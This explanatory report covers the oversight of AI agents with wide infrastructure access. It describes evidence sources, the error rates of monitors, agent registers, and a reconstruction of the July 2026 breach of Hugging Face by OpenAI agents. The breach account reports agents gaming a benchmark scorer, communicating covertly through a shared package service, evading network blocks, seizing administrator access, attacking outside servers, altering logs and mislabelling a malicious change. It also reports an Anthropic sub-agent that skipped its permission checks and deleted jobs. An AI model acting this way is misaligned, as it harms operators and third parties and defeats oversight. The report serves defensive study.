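# Monitoring what AI systems with wide infrastructure access actually do

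## What wide infrastructure access is and why it makes oversight harder

An AI system has wide infrastructure access when it can act on many machines or sites at once, using credentials and network permissions that an organisation has given it. The operator is the organisation that runs the system and is responsible for what it does. Oversight here means the operator's ability to find out what the system does, preferably as it happens, and to have good reason to believe what it finds.

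Many of these systems are agents. An agent is an AI model that chooses actions and uses tools to carry them out over many steps, usually without a person approving each one. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists managing calendars, analysing security data, and building and deploying software among the likely uses in companies. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five partner agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, adds that some agents can create further agents to handle parts of a task. The guidance advises organisations never to grant agents broad or unrestricted access, and to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive work.

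Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that by April its internal use of autonomous agents had reached a scale that traditional methods of access control and monitoring were not built for. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) had already assessed three remedies: identifiers that show which agent is involved in an interaction, real-time monitoring, and activity logs.

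A run is an agent's work on one task, from start to finish. Suppose an operator asks an agent to renew the security certificate on a web server. The model writes some text about how to proceed, then requests an action, such as listing the files in a folder. Each request is a tool call, which may be a shell command (a typed instruction to a computer), a file write or a web request. Software around the model executes the call and returns the result. The model reads it and requests the next action, and this repeats until the agent declares the task finished. The transcript is the text record of the whole run.

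To do this, the agent needs credentials, the secret keys or tokens a program uses to prove its identity to a service and get permission to act there. It may also need outbound network access, which is permission to open connections from the operator's machines to systems elsewhere, including the public internet. Data can leave through these connections, and unvetted material can come in.

A task's scope is the written statement of which systems and actions the task permits. An agent's reach is every system it can affect, directly or through other services. An agent that renews certificates might have a scope of one server but a reach of several hundred, if its credential works on all of them.

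### Agent fleets and numerical controllers

Some AI systems with wide access are numerical controllers rather than language systems. They read sensors and adjust equipment, often at many sites, to meet a target such as lower energy use. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo et al., 2022) describes one that DeepMind, Google and the building-systems company Trane Technologies tested live at two facilities, with energy savings of about 9% and 13%. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that the learned program changed the targets of an existing, trusted controller rather than controlling the equipment directly.

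A controller of this sort has a short list of possible actions, and its designers can guarantee limits on them. For example, they can prevent it from requesting a temperature below a set minimum. They can only predict the sensor readings that follow, because those depend on the weather, the occupants and the state of the machinery. A complete log of the controller's settings is therefore easy to keep and fairly easy to read, but it is harder for the operator to work out what those settings caused.

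With a fleet of language-model agents, by contrast, nobody can list in advance everything an agent might do, because a shell command can be almost any string of text. A single command can also start a program that performs thousands of operations of its own. The operator may therefore struggle to establish what the system did, let alone what resulted from it. However, language-model agents also produce written reasoning, a form of evidence that a numerical controller never provides.

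### The four kinds of evidence

To learn what an AI system did, an operator can draw on the system's own report, its chain of thought, its recorded actions, and the effects visible on the infrastructure. A scenario in the Australian Signals Directorate's guidance helps to distinguish these sources. An organisation gives an agent broad write access so that it can install security patches on company devices. A malicious insider asks the agent to apply a patch everywhere and also to clean up the firewall logs, which record the network traffic that the firewall allowed or refused. The agent does both because its permissions allow it to.

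The agent's own report consists of what it tells the user at the end and any comments or descriptions it attaches to its work. In the scenario, it might read "patch applied to all devices", which would be true but leave out the part that matters. A report is quick to read and often points to the right place to look, but it isn't evidence of its own accuracy, and it can be false. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied the July 2026 breach by OpenAI's agents of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They found that one agent had given an innocuous and inaccurate description to a malicious change it proposed in a private code repository.

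The chain of thought is the text a model writes while working out what to do, before or between its actions. It is the only one of the four that bears directly on the model's purpose. For the patching agent, it might show whether the model took the deletion for routine housekeeping or recognised that it would destroy evidence. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that circumvented a security check and said so, both in its reasoning and in its comments to the user. But a model need not write down everything that influences its choice, so the absence of a bad intention in the text is weak evidence that there was none. Anthropic tries to avoid rewarding or penalising models for what their chains of thought contain, because doing so could teach them to hide their actual reasoning. In 2026 it found that a fraction of its training runs had accidentally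 rewarded or penalised models in this way.

Recorded actions are the agent's tool calls, their results, and the log entries that other services write when the agent uses them. In the scenario, they would include the deletion command even if the agent's report omitted it. They are the natural basis for reconstructing a run because they show its steps in order. But they don't show why the agent took a step, and they may cover only the system that keeps them. A call that launches a script appears as one line, and the script's own actions are recorded elsewhere or not at all.

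Finally, there are effects, such as patched devices, missing log files, new user accounts, unusual traffic or a rise in temperature. Equipment outside the agent's control can often measure these, which makes them the best check on the other three. But they tend to appear late, and an effect alone seldom identifies who caused it. The operator also sees only the effects it has chosen to measure. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an agent told to maximise the time a system stays running, which might disable security updates to avoid restarts. An operator that measured only running time would see good results and miss the disabled updates.

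A numerical controller provides three of the four kinds of evidence. Its forecasts serve as its own report, its settings record its actions, and meters and sensors measure the effects. Even though such a system is comparatively easy to interpret, these kinds of evidence can diverge. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review of the field, identifies a gap in the research, which rarely connects a prediction's accuracy to the energy it saved.

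A second piece of evidence about an agent's activity carries more weight if it comes from a source the agent can't alter. If the agent's summary and its activity log both sit on a machine it can alter, their agreement is only weak evidence that they are accurate. It is much stronger evidence if the log matches the records of a network device that the agent can't touch.

### A fleet to count with

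An operator might have 1,000 agents spread evenly over 20 sites. If each agent completes 10 runs a day and each run contains 200 tool calls, that makes 10,000 runs and 2 million tool calls a day, or 500 runs and 100,000 calls at each site.

These figures are invented but plausible. Wijk and colleagues report that the OpenAI tests behind the Hugging Face breach launched tens of thousands of agents. AI developers also now allow some runs to last for days or weeks, so runs in the imagined fleet are short by comparison.

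### Five difficulties that wide access creates

**Harmless-looking steps can add up to a forbidden outcome.** Most permission systems check one action at a time. Suppose an agent is allowed to read customer records, write summaries for colleagues, and publish release notes on a public website. If it reads the records, summarizes them, and puts the summary in the release notes, each call passes its own check, but the operator's customer data is now public. No check on a single call can detect this, because the problem is the sequence of calls. OpenAI had the same problem with its long-running model and concluded that a monitor has to evaluate the whole run.

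Judging sequences of steps is much more work than judging single steps. A run of 200 calls contains 200 individual actions but 19,900 pairs and more than 1.3 million sets of three. A reader doesn't need to test every combination, but does have to remember the early steps while looking at the late ones. The reader also has to know the task's scope, since publishing a summary, for example, may be exactly what the operator wanted. Wide access makes this harder because the steps may happen on different machines, so that no single machine's log contains the whole sequence.

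**Shared services can link systems that the operator wants to keep apart.** Engineers commonly isolate agents in sandboxes, which are computing environments with restricted outside connections. Suppose agents A and B run in separate sandboxes with no direct connection, but both get software packages from the same internal service. If A can leave anything on that service that B can later read, A can affect B. If the service can fetch material from the internet, A may also be able to reach the internet through it, even though the operator gave A no internet access.

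The operator therefore has to trace an agent's reach link by link, starting with the systems the agent can contact, adding whatever those systems can contact on its behalf, and continuing until nothing new appears. Cutting a direct connection to a system doesn't reduce the agent's reach if another path leads there. The imagined fleet of 1,000 agents has 499,500 possible pairs, and a single service that every agent can write to and read from connects all of those pairs.

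According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's agents had no direct internet access but reached the internet and one another through a shared package service. Wijk and colleagues count roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged messages this way, although each was supposed to work in isolation. People can also link agents through trust, without a shared machine. The Australian Signals Directorate describes an organisation where other agents come to accept a purchasing agent's outputs without checking them, so whoever controls the purchasing agent gains influence over the others.

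**Shared credentials hide who acted.** When a program contacts a service, the service usually records the credential the program presented. If each agent has its own credential, that record identifies the agent. If the 50 agents at a site share one, the record could have come from any of their 500 runs that day. If the whole fleet shares one, it could have come from any of the day's 10,000 runs. The investigator must then find the run responsible by matching the record's time and contents against the transcripts, which works only if the transcripts are complete and the clocks are synchronized.

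Sharing a credential is convenient because there is only one key to issue and renew. Before the breach, many of OpenAI's research workloads used the same credential for the package service, and the company removed it from new workloads in early July. Giving each agent its own key doesn't fully solve the problem. The Australian Signals Directorate describes cases where an attacker with little access persuades or hijacks an agent that has much more. The resulting log entries carry a trusted identity and look legitimate, which delays detection. For this reason, Booth and colleagues want records that link each action to a specific non-human identity and to the person who authorised it. They ask industry to help work out how to do this, and their draft contains no finished method.

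**The system may be able to change its own records.** Logs are files, so an agent can change the record of its actions if it can reach the machine that stores them and has permission to write there. To delete the firewall logs, the patching agent in the scenario above needed only broad write access and an instruction. Wide access makes this more likely because it puts more of the operator's machines within the agent's reach, including those that store or forward logs.

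Evidence conflicts on whether AI agents have altered the logs used to monitor them. Wijk and colleagues found altered records of tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts they examined from the Hugging Face breach, all of them small and obvious tests. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. Even in Wijk and colleagues' more alarming account, the agents left visible traces while preparing the alterations. The researchers saw no successful erasure of earlier entries, though they could not rule it out.

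Ordinary faults can also leave gaps in the record. Most of the transcripts in that investigation lacked a small part of the agent's activity, partly because the computing environments had restarted. From a gap alone, the operator often can't tell whether an agent removed something or a machine rebooted. Booth and colleagues list tamper-proof logging of what agents do and intend among their open questions.

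**The agents make more tool calls than people can read.** Someone who spent ten seconds on each call would get through 2,880 in eight hours. The operator would need nearly 700 such people to read the imagined fleet's daily output, and none of them would have time to think about how one call related to another. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) observes that agents can automatically produce detailed records of their activities, which makes them more legible than human workers in some ways, but that they also act at a speed and scale that defeat traditional monitoring. Both observations are correct, and the detail in the records is part of the reason people can't read them all.

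When there are too many transcripts for people to read, investigators have to use AI models to read them, so the models' error rates matter a great deal. Wijk and colleagues had six days on site and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments in which models process text). They delegated most of the analysis to AI agents, at a cost of roughly $400,000 in computing credits. They judge that the investigation would have been impossible in the time available without AI help, which seems plainly true. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the investigators could check only in places. One agent overlooked a large amount of data, and nobody noticed for some time. Another summarised the misleadingly labelled code change without making clear that it was deceptive. The investigators could not rule out deliberate deception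 by the agents, which ran on one of the two models involved in the breach.

### Counting a monitor's errors

A monitor is a program, often itself an AI model, that reads records of runs and flags suspicious ones. Three numbers describe how well it works. Recall is the share of bad runs that it flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless runs that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged runs that are bad.

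Suppose that 10 of the fleet's 10,000 daily runs are truly bad, and that the monitor has a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1%. Rounded to whole runs, a day looks like this:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Truly bad runs | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Harmless runs | 100 | 9,890 | 9,990 |
| All runs | 108 | 9,892 | 10,000 |

Recall is 8 out of 10. The false-positive rate is 100 out of 9,990. Precision is 8 out of 108, or about 7%, so more than nine flags in ten are false alarms, from a monitor that is wrong about only one harmless run in a hundred. The cause is the rarity of bad runs. In general,

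precision = (recall × bad runs) ÷ (recall × bad runs + false-positive rate × harmless runs).

With one bad run a day instead of ten, the same monitor's precision falls below 1%. With ten bad runs and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, precision rises to about 44%. Perfect recall would raise the precision in the table only to about 9%. When bad runs are this rare, an operator who wants fewer wasted reviews therefore gains far more from lowering the false-positive rate than from improving recall.

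Low precision takes up reviewers' time. If each flag takes 20 minutes to review, 108 flags take 36 hours, the full working day of four or five people. Low precision may also worsen reviewers' judgement, since someone who has dismissed a dozen false alarms in a row has some reason to expect the next flag to be false too. Anthropic found that its human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags about defective training environments as false positives, so those environments stayed in use longer. The company doesn't say that fatigue was the reason, and the flags didn't concern runs by deployed agents.

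These figures assume that the monitor examines every run. The share of activity it examines is its coverage. If it examines a random half of the runs, it will catch, on average, 4 of the 10 bad ones. Before its changes in the summer of 2026, Anthropic reviewed some high-risk evaluations of its models in real time, but it generally ran automated reviews after the fact, on only a sample of evaluation transcripts.

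Precision is also easier for an operator to measure than recall. The operator can calculate precision by checking the 108 flagged runs by hand. Recall depends on how many bad runs the monitor missed, in this case two among 9,892 unflagged runs that nobody has any particular reason to open. To estimate recall, the operator has to search a sample of unflagged runs, or plant bad runs and see how many the monitor catches. A random sample of 500 unflagged runs would contain neither of the missed runs about nine times in ten.

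## The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face: which records showed it and who noticed

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's production systems. Three parties have since published accounts of the breach, each based on different records. OpenAI had its own alerts, service logs and transcripts. Hugging Face had its platform's logs. Wijk and colleagues, from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, had many of the agents' transcripts and a copy of the messages the agents left for one another. Together, the accounts let readers compare when a record first showed something wrong with when a person understood it.

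The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can exploit known flaws in software. An agent proves success by retrieving a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI switched off some of its usual safeguards for the tests so that the results would reflect the models' full abilities. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. Of the benchmark's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. Agents that had no legitimate way to finish a task looked for other ways to finish it.

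### Early signs, April to June

The first trace dates from 20 April, when an agent wrote a file to the package service that OpenAI's agents used to fetch software. On 12 May an agent in a training run could not find a data file it needed and left a note on the service asking whether another agent had it. The next day other agents found such notes and began to leave their own, using the service as a message board. By 26 May agents had also used the service to reach the internet.

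Both the service and the transcripts held evidence of this. The notes were files visible to anyone who listed the service's contents, and the agent that left the first one had considered the idea in its chain of thought. Around 26 May, an internal team at OpenAI observed an agent using the message board and instances of disallowed internet access. OpenAI doesn't say which record the team was reading or what it concluded. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the board's existence was not apparent to the leaders who handled the next incident in July, so the team's observation had apparently never reached the people who could have acted on it.

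Also on 26 May, agents in an unrelated workload used Hugging Face credentials that users had accidentally exposed on the web, and created a repository on the platform. OpenAI's logs contain these requests, which were made more than six weeks before the July breach. One of them is the earliest confirmed case of the company's agents writing a file to an outside platform. OpenAI has found no evidence that this activity led to the breach. It doesn't report that anyone noticed the activity at the time, unless it was part of the internet access that the internal team saw.

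The first alert OpenAI reports came a month later. On the evening of 26 June, agents gained administrator access to the package service and created two accounts there. The next day a cybersecurity monitoring tool flagged a port sweep, a systematic check for responsive network services, in the research environment. The evidence was network activity, not anything an agent had written. Responders traced the sweep to an ExploitGym evaluation and found that its agents were using the package service as a message board and a route to other systems. The on-call staff then advised that nobody needed to stop the run.

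The responders had a genuine alert, had found its source and had described the behaviour accurately, but they still let the run continue. OpenAI gives no reason for the advice. The alert may have looked like agents doing what OpenAI had asked of them, since port sweeps are unremarkable in a test of hacking ability. But Wijk and colleagues report that the task's instructions allowed an agent to use only one specified flaw in its target program. The responders also seem to have missed the most serious fact, that the agents had held administrator access since the previous evening. OpenAI dates the discovery of that access to 5 July.

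### The outage and the restart

Late on 4 July the agents' traffic overloaded the package service and took it down. A monitoring alert on 5 July led responders to examine the service itself, where they found an unauthorised user account, unauthorised repositories and extensions that could run commands. This time the evidence was in the service's configuration, and the responders correctly identified an administrator-level compromise. They took the service offline the same day, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. OpenAI had a rebuilt version running early on 6 July and reported the flaw to the software's developer, JFrog, that day. It resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July.

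This was a quick and fairly thorough response to a software flaw. But OpenAI was also dealing with agents that kept looking for ways to reach one another and the internet, and the rebuilt service still had some. The leaders in charge did not yet understand what the communication between agents meant, even though the 27 June responders had identified the message board eight days earlier.

The rebuild also had the side effect of clearing the board, which removed the most readable evidence of the agents' activity from the live service just when someone might have started asking about it. OpenAI says it preserved the old service's storage, but Wijk and colleagues saw only one transcript from before the rebuild and none of the board messages from 26 June to 6 July. They had to rely on OpenAI's assurance that nothing critical to the incident was missing.

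On 6 July, less than twelve hours after coming online, the rebuilt service blocked three attempts to reach outside addresses. An attempt succeeded just after midnight on 8 July, about three hours after the earliest run in Wijk and colleagues' data began. (All times are in UTC.) That afternoon agents set up a new message board on the service, and in the evening they set up a second, which became the main one. Three hours after the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

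### The breach, 9 to 13 July

On 9 July OpenAI's network controls blocked one agent's attempt to reach the internet, but the agent then got around them. On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and posted them to the board. Other agents requested access to private datasets on Hugging Face. According to Wijk and colleagues, some were rejected as bots because their requests came from an OpenAI server. There was therefore evidence of unusual activity between the two companies a day before the breach, but neither company reports that a person looked into it.

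An agent first obtained internal information from a Hugging Face production server at 04:38 on Saturday 11 July, and by late afternoon an agent was running its own commands there. In under 13 hours the agents went from one compromised process to administrator-level access across several groups of machines. They eventually ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

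Hugging Face later recovered about 17,600 of the attackers' actions. About two-thirds of them took place over the weekend, 7,677 on Saturday and 3,892 on Sunday, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, which takes its daily figures from the company's timeline.

At about 01:30 on Sunday, a large share of the agents stopped at once. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, but they think an outside process killed the runs, because the agents had not been discussing an approaching budget limit. As far as the published evidence shows, neither company's monitoring ended the busiest phase of the attack. The remaining agents still managed to download Hugging Face's source code early on Monday 13 July. Hugging Face cut off their access that day. The last action it recovered took place at 14:14, about 58 hours after the first disclosure of internal information.

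Hugging Face had detected the intrusion from effects on its own machines. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says that language models sort the company's security telemetry, the measurements and events that its systems produce. Hugging Face flagged the compromise by correlating several signals. The disclosure dates the detection to "earlier this week" but doesn't give the time of the first flag. The repairs it lists include a change to ensure that a serious signal pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week. That suggests the weekend may have delayed the human response, though Hugging Face doesn't say so.

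Analysing the attack required a second set of records. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's explanation that it recovered the actions from logs on a sandbox the attackers had used, then matched them with its own platform logs. The recovered actions start on 9 July, two days before the intrusion into Hugging Face's production servers, so the platform logs alone would not have shown the preparation. The agents had also encrypted much of the material.

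Hugging Face used AI models to read the logs, but the commercial models it tried first refused because their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator's requests from an attacker's. It switched to GLM-5.2, a model with publicly available weights that it could run on its own machines, and finished in hours what it says would usually take days. Wijk and colleagues had the same problem when they used GPT-5.6 Sol to read transcripts, until OpenAI gave them access without the cybersecurity filters. Operators that plan to use AI models to investigate incidents should check beforehand that those models will process attack data.

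### How two companies found that they had one incident

By 16 July Hugging Face knew what the attackers had done and had concluded that an autonomous agent system was responsible, but it did not know which model the agents ran on. OpenAI had the transcripts, which identified the model, but did not yet suspect its own agents. It contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Willison's (2026) summary of OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates this contact to 16 July.

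By then, the evidence OpenAI needed was on its own package service. At the height of the attack, roughly 60% of the messages and files on the board were about Hugging Face. When OpenAI later assembled transcripts for Wijk and colleagues, it found the first batch partly by searching for mentions of Hugging Face's web domain. The same search on 16 July would probably have revealed the connection. It would also have returned many harmless runs, since agents have ordinary reasons to use a site that hosts models and datasets. But the public disclosure had given OpenAI a reason to look through them.

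The alert that finally led OpenAI to its agents came at 12:03 on 19 July, when a cybersecurity monitoring tool flagged unusual calls to an identity system, the software that decides what each account may do. The calls came from roles belonging to the package service. Agents had regained administrator access to that service six days earlier, on 13 July. Responders connected the alert to an ExploitGym run but saw no sign of a link to Hugging Face.

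They began stopping the runs at 17:37, five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, agents had taken control of one of the underlying machines and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's monitoring tool. OpenAI has since set time limits for staff who receive serious alerts.

Credentials linked the two companies' investigations. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials in files from an outside storage account that the agents had been using. They contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace the credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while responding to an intrusion into its own systems, and that it had also found the network name of OpenAI's package service and the same storage account during its investigation.

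A matching credential is strong evidence because two investigators would not find the same long string by chance. It isn't conclusive when credentials have leaked publicly, as some had in this case, because two unrelated intruders could have obtained the same one. The storage account made that explanation much less likely, and the name of OpenAI's service pointed directly to where the attack had come from. All three were exact identifiers, so the companies could compare them without agreeing on a theory of the attack or exchanging their full logs.

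The match depended on OpenAI asking, however. Hugging Face had seen the name of OpenAI's service, but the published accounts don't say when, or whether it had already treated the name as a clue to the attacker's identity. If OpenAI had revoked the credentials automatically, without speaking to anyone, the two investigations might have run separately for longer.

### What the counts cover

Wijk and colleagues found that the roughly 1,200 agents on the main board posted more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The agents on the board were a small minority of those OpenAI had launched. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% took part, some perhaps only briefly.

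The copy of the board contained about 20 million entries, of which 1.2 million began with the marker that agents used for communication. Most of the marked entries were fragments of roughly 6,000 files that agents had split up for posting. About 63,000 were separate messages, and a few thousand more were hard to classify. Counting every marked entry as a message would overstate the number of messages about seventeenfold.

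There are several gaps in these data:

- **Other channels.** The copy covers only one location on the package service. Agents also communicated elsewhere on the service, through outside services and through Hugging Face datasets. OpenAI estimates that the copy holds at least 95% of the unsanctioned communication on the package service itself.
- **Selection.** OpenAI found most of the transcripts by searching for the main board's name, so an agent that used only other channels could be missing. To check this, Wijk and colleagues traced 100 random messages back to the agents that wrote them. They concluded that agents in the dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.
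- **Incomplete transcripts.** Allowing for the gaps in the transcripts, Wijk and colleagues put their coverage of agents' activity on the board at a little over 90%.
- **Timing.** Individual actions had no timestamps. Wijk and colleagues reconstructed approximate times and checked the method against exact times for 20 tool calls.
- **Dates.** Their investigation stopped at 13 July, so it did not cover the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI took the copy of the board on 20 July, after agents had gained enough access to edit it. The investigators think that material changes are unlikely but can't exclude them.

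None of these gaps casts much doubt on the scale of the incident. They cast more doubt on claims that something never happened, such as claims that no agent used a private channel or managed to erase a message.

The transcripts also contain the most direct evidence of the agents' purpose, which Hugging Face's logs could not show. OpenAI's technical report describes agents trying to cheat by finding solutions online. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the benchmark's automated scorer worked. Many had already worked out the right flag but believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it, which OpenAI's version did not do. Both accounts describe cheating, but Wijk and colleagues' account explains why the agents continued after they had the answer. OpenAI acknowledges in its blog post on the incident that many did continue.

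### Whether detection or response failed

It is tempting to conclude that OpenAI's detection worked and its response failed. A team saw the message board in May, an alert fired in June and another in July, yet the breach went ahead. OpenAI itself says that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The delays tell a more mixed story:

| Activity | Began | Noticed | Stopped |
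|---|---|---|---|
| First message board | 12 May | About 26 May, by an internal team | 6 July, as a side effect of the rebuild |
| Administrator access to the package service | 26 June | 5 July, after an outage | 5 July |
| New message board and internet access | 8 July | 19–20 July | 20 July |
| Intrusion into Hugging Face | 11 July | By 13 July, by Hugging Face | 13 July |
| Renewed administrator access to the package service | 13 July | 19 July | From 19 July |

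The response to the first message board clearly failed. The rebuild came about six weeks after the internal team saw the board. During those weeks, the responders to the June alert also saw it and let the run continue.

For the breach itself, OpenAI failed to detect the attack, rather than failing to respond to an alert. Its account mentions no alert about these agents between the restart on 7 July and the alert on 19 July, and the whole attack on Hugging Face took place within those twelve days. This conclusion relies on OpenAI's list of alerts, which Wijk and colleagues had no remit to check, so it could change if an alert from that period was missed or dismissed.

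A port sweep, a service failure and unusual identity calls triggered the alerts that OpenAI reports. All were effects on its own infrastructure, which helps explain why other activity raised no alert. Monitoring of this kind works well when an intrusion disturbs the operator's network in a familiar way, but it is less useful when agents leave notes on a service they have permission to use, or attack somebody else's servers. The transcripts described both activities openly, but OpenAI had focused its monitoring of chains of thought on internal coding work, not research runs like these. It now says that the current version of that monitoring would have paged staff more than a day before the breach.

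Neither explanation fits the response of 5 July. Responders noticed the compromise, acted within hours and repaired the flaw they had found, yet agents were back on the internet within three days. The responders had treated the incident as a software fault, but the agents' behaviour was also a cause. The evidence for this was spread among different people. The team in May had seen the message board and the internet access, the responders in June had seen the board and the route into other systems, and those in July had found the administrator access. Together, these observations showed that agents were cooperating without permission and had taken over a shared service. OpenAI now plans to bring such reports into a single incident process.

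An earlier response might also have changed the model itself. OpenAI says the agents that set up a new board on 8 July ran on a model it had trained while the first board and the route to the internet were open. Willison's timeline dates the start of training for a "highly persistent" model, apparently the same one, to 11 June, about 16 days after the internal team had seen the board in use. If OpenAI had closed the board and the internet route in late May, the model would have had less opportunity to learn to use them. By the 27 June alert, training had been under way for more than two weeks, and stopping one evaluation would not have undone that training.

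## Listing the agents, their identities and what they can reach

An operator has to know which agents it has before it can record or review what they do. In June, OpenAI's responders had to trace a port sweep back to the evaluation that caused it. Such tracing is faster with a register that lists every agent, sub-agent (an agent that another agent starts to handle part of its task) and controller the operator runs. The register needs enough detail to find the person responsible for each system and to stop that system.

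### What goes in the register

Here are two invented entries, one for an agent that renews a web server's security certificate and one for a controller that manages a building's cooling:

| Field | Certificate agent | Cooling controller |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | A named engineer, with a deputy | The site's plant manager |
| Model version | Exact model, plus the software that runs it | Version of the learned program |
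| Purpose | Renew a certificate before it expires | Use less energy for cooling |
| Scope | One certificate on one server | Temperature targets within fixed limits |
| Credentials | A one-hour token for that server | An account on the building's control system |
| Logging status | Time the last record arrived | Time the last record arrived |
| Means of being stopped | End the run and cancel its token | Hand control back to the ordinary controller |

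If a fault turns up in one model, the operator can use the recorded model version to find every agent that runs on it. The fields for logging status and how to stop the agent are probably the most likely to be wrong, since logging and stop mechanisms can both fail without anyone noticing.

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, which assesses the dangers from its own models, describes a logging failure of this sort. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), one setting switched off the filters that block biological-weapons content for all of the company's roughly 50,000 human-feedback contractors from May 2025 to April 2026. The same setting stopped the system from recording what the filters would have flagged, so nothing reached a reviewer. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* puts the number of unfiltered exchanges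 at 133 million. Anthropic later reviewed the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of concerning misuse.

The entries above give the time of the last log record, which software can update and check, because a typed note such as "logging on" would stay in the register after logging stopped. The operator should also test the method for stopping each agent on a harmless run. Ending an agent's process may leave its sub-agents running, and revoking a shared credential stops every other agent that uses it.

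People can't keep such a register by hand. If each of the 10,000 daily runs in the imagined fleet starts three sub-agents, the operator has 30,000 sub-agents a day to list, many of which exist for only a few minutes. The software that launches agents has to write the entries, and it should not start an agent without one. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) proposes identifiers for instances of AI systems, such as a particular chat session, just as aviation identifies each Boeing 747 as well as the type. An operator needs a lasting entry for each kind of agent and a short automatic one for each run or sub-agent.

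### Anthropic's deleted jobs

Another case in the Risk Report involved sub-agents that Anthropic was not monitoring. According to rud.is, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic was not logging that employee's use of AI or covering it with automated monitoring. Old instructions that nobody had revisited led the agent to start sub-agents with their permission checks switched off. These sub-agents were also unmonitored, and one deleted a large number of computing jobs that people and programs had submitted to the cluster.

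Anthropic found out about the sub-agents because the jobs were gone. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake. That is plausible, but Anthropic has no monitoring record to check it against, and an agent with worse aims could have caused the same damage.

Anthropic's current blocking controls would very likely have stopped the sub-agents from skipping the checks. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi quotes the company's admission that its monitoring still misses some employees and some usage on clusters of this kind. Anthropic says in its 31 August post that it has since extended monitoring to most other forms of internal agent use and is building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

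A register alone would not have saved the jobs. But if the launching software had blocked any agent without an entry and a working log, the sub-agents would either have left a record or never have run. A credential that could delete only the jobs its own run had created would have made the mistake harmless. The sub-agents drew attention because they did damage. If other unmonitored sub-agents ran on the cluster and broke nothing, nobody would have found them this way, so this one case doesn't show how many there were.

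### Finding agents that nobody registered

An operator can look for unregistered agents before they break something, mostly with records that it already keeps for other reasons.

Cloud identity logs record which accounts and credentials acted, and when. The operator checks them against the register and asks for an explanation of each credential that has no entry. Most of these will belong to ordinary programs. The method works badly for agents that run on an employee's computer under the employee's own account, because the log then contains only the employee's name.

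Bills from model providers can reveal some of the agents missing from the register. Providers usually break down charges by API key or project, so spending that matches no entry in the register can be traced to an unlisted agent, or at least to someone who can explain the charge. The operator's bills won't show subscriptions that employees pay for themselves or models that run on the operator's own hardware.

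Records of outbound traffic can reveal the personal subscription, since they include connections from company machines to model providers. They won't reveal an agent that runs on a software vendor's servers and acts through an account the operator granted it, but the identity logs should contain that account.

An operator can also use two incomplete lists to estimate roughly how many agents both have missed. Suppose the bills reveal 40 unregistered agents, the traffic records reveal 30, and 20 appear on both lists. The operator has found 50 agents. The traffic records include half of the agents on the billing list (20 of 40). If they include half of all unregistered agents, the total is 60, so about 10 remain hidden. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way. The calculation assumes that appearing on one list doesn't make an agent more likely to appear on the other. That is doubtful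 because an agent running on a local model appears on neither list, so the true number is probably higher.

Anthropic found out by accident that its list of transcripts to check for incidents was incomplete. After OpenAI disclosed its breach, Anthropic scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity evaluations in which it believed Claude could have obtained internet access, and identified three incidents. Anthropic explains in its assessment of the incidents that the scan relied on a search by AI agents, and it missed a set of transcripts from evaluations that also turned out to have internet access. Staff came across these in August while gathering material to share with METR, and found a fourth incident among them, from January 2026.

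### One credential for each run

An agent in the register still has to prove which agent it is whenever it contacts a service. OpenAI's research workloads used a shared credential for the package service, and this practice is common. *Back to the Future*, a post by two NIST identity specialists, calls credential sharing a bad idea in all contexts. It argues that every agent should have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the identity of the person or system that operates it.

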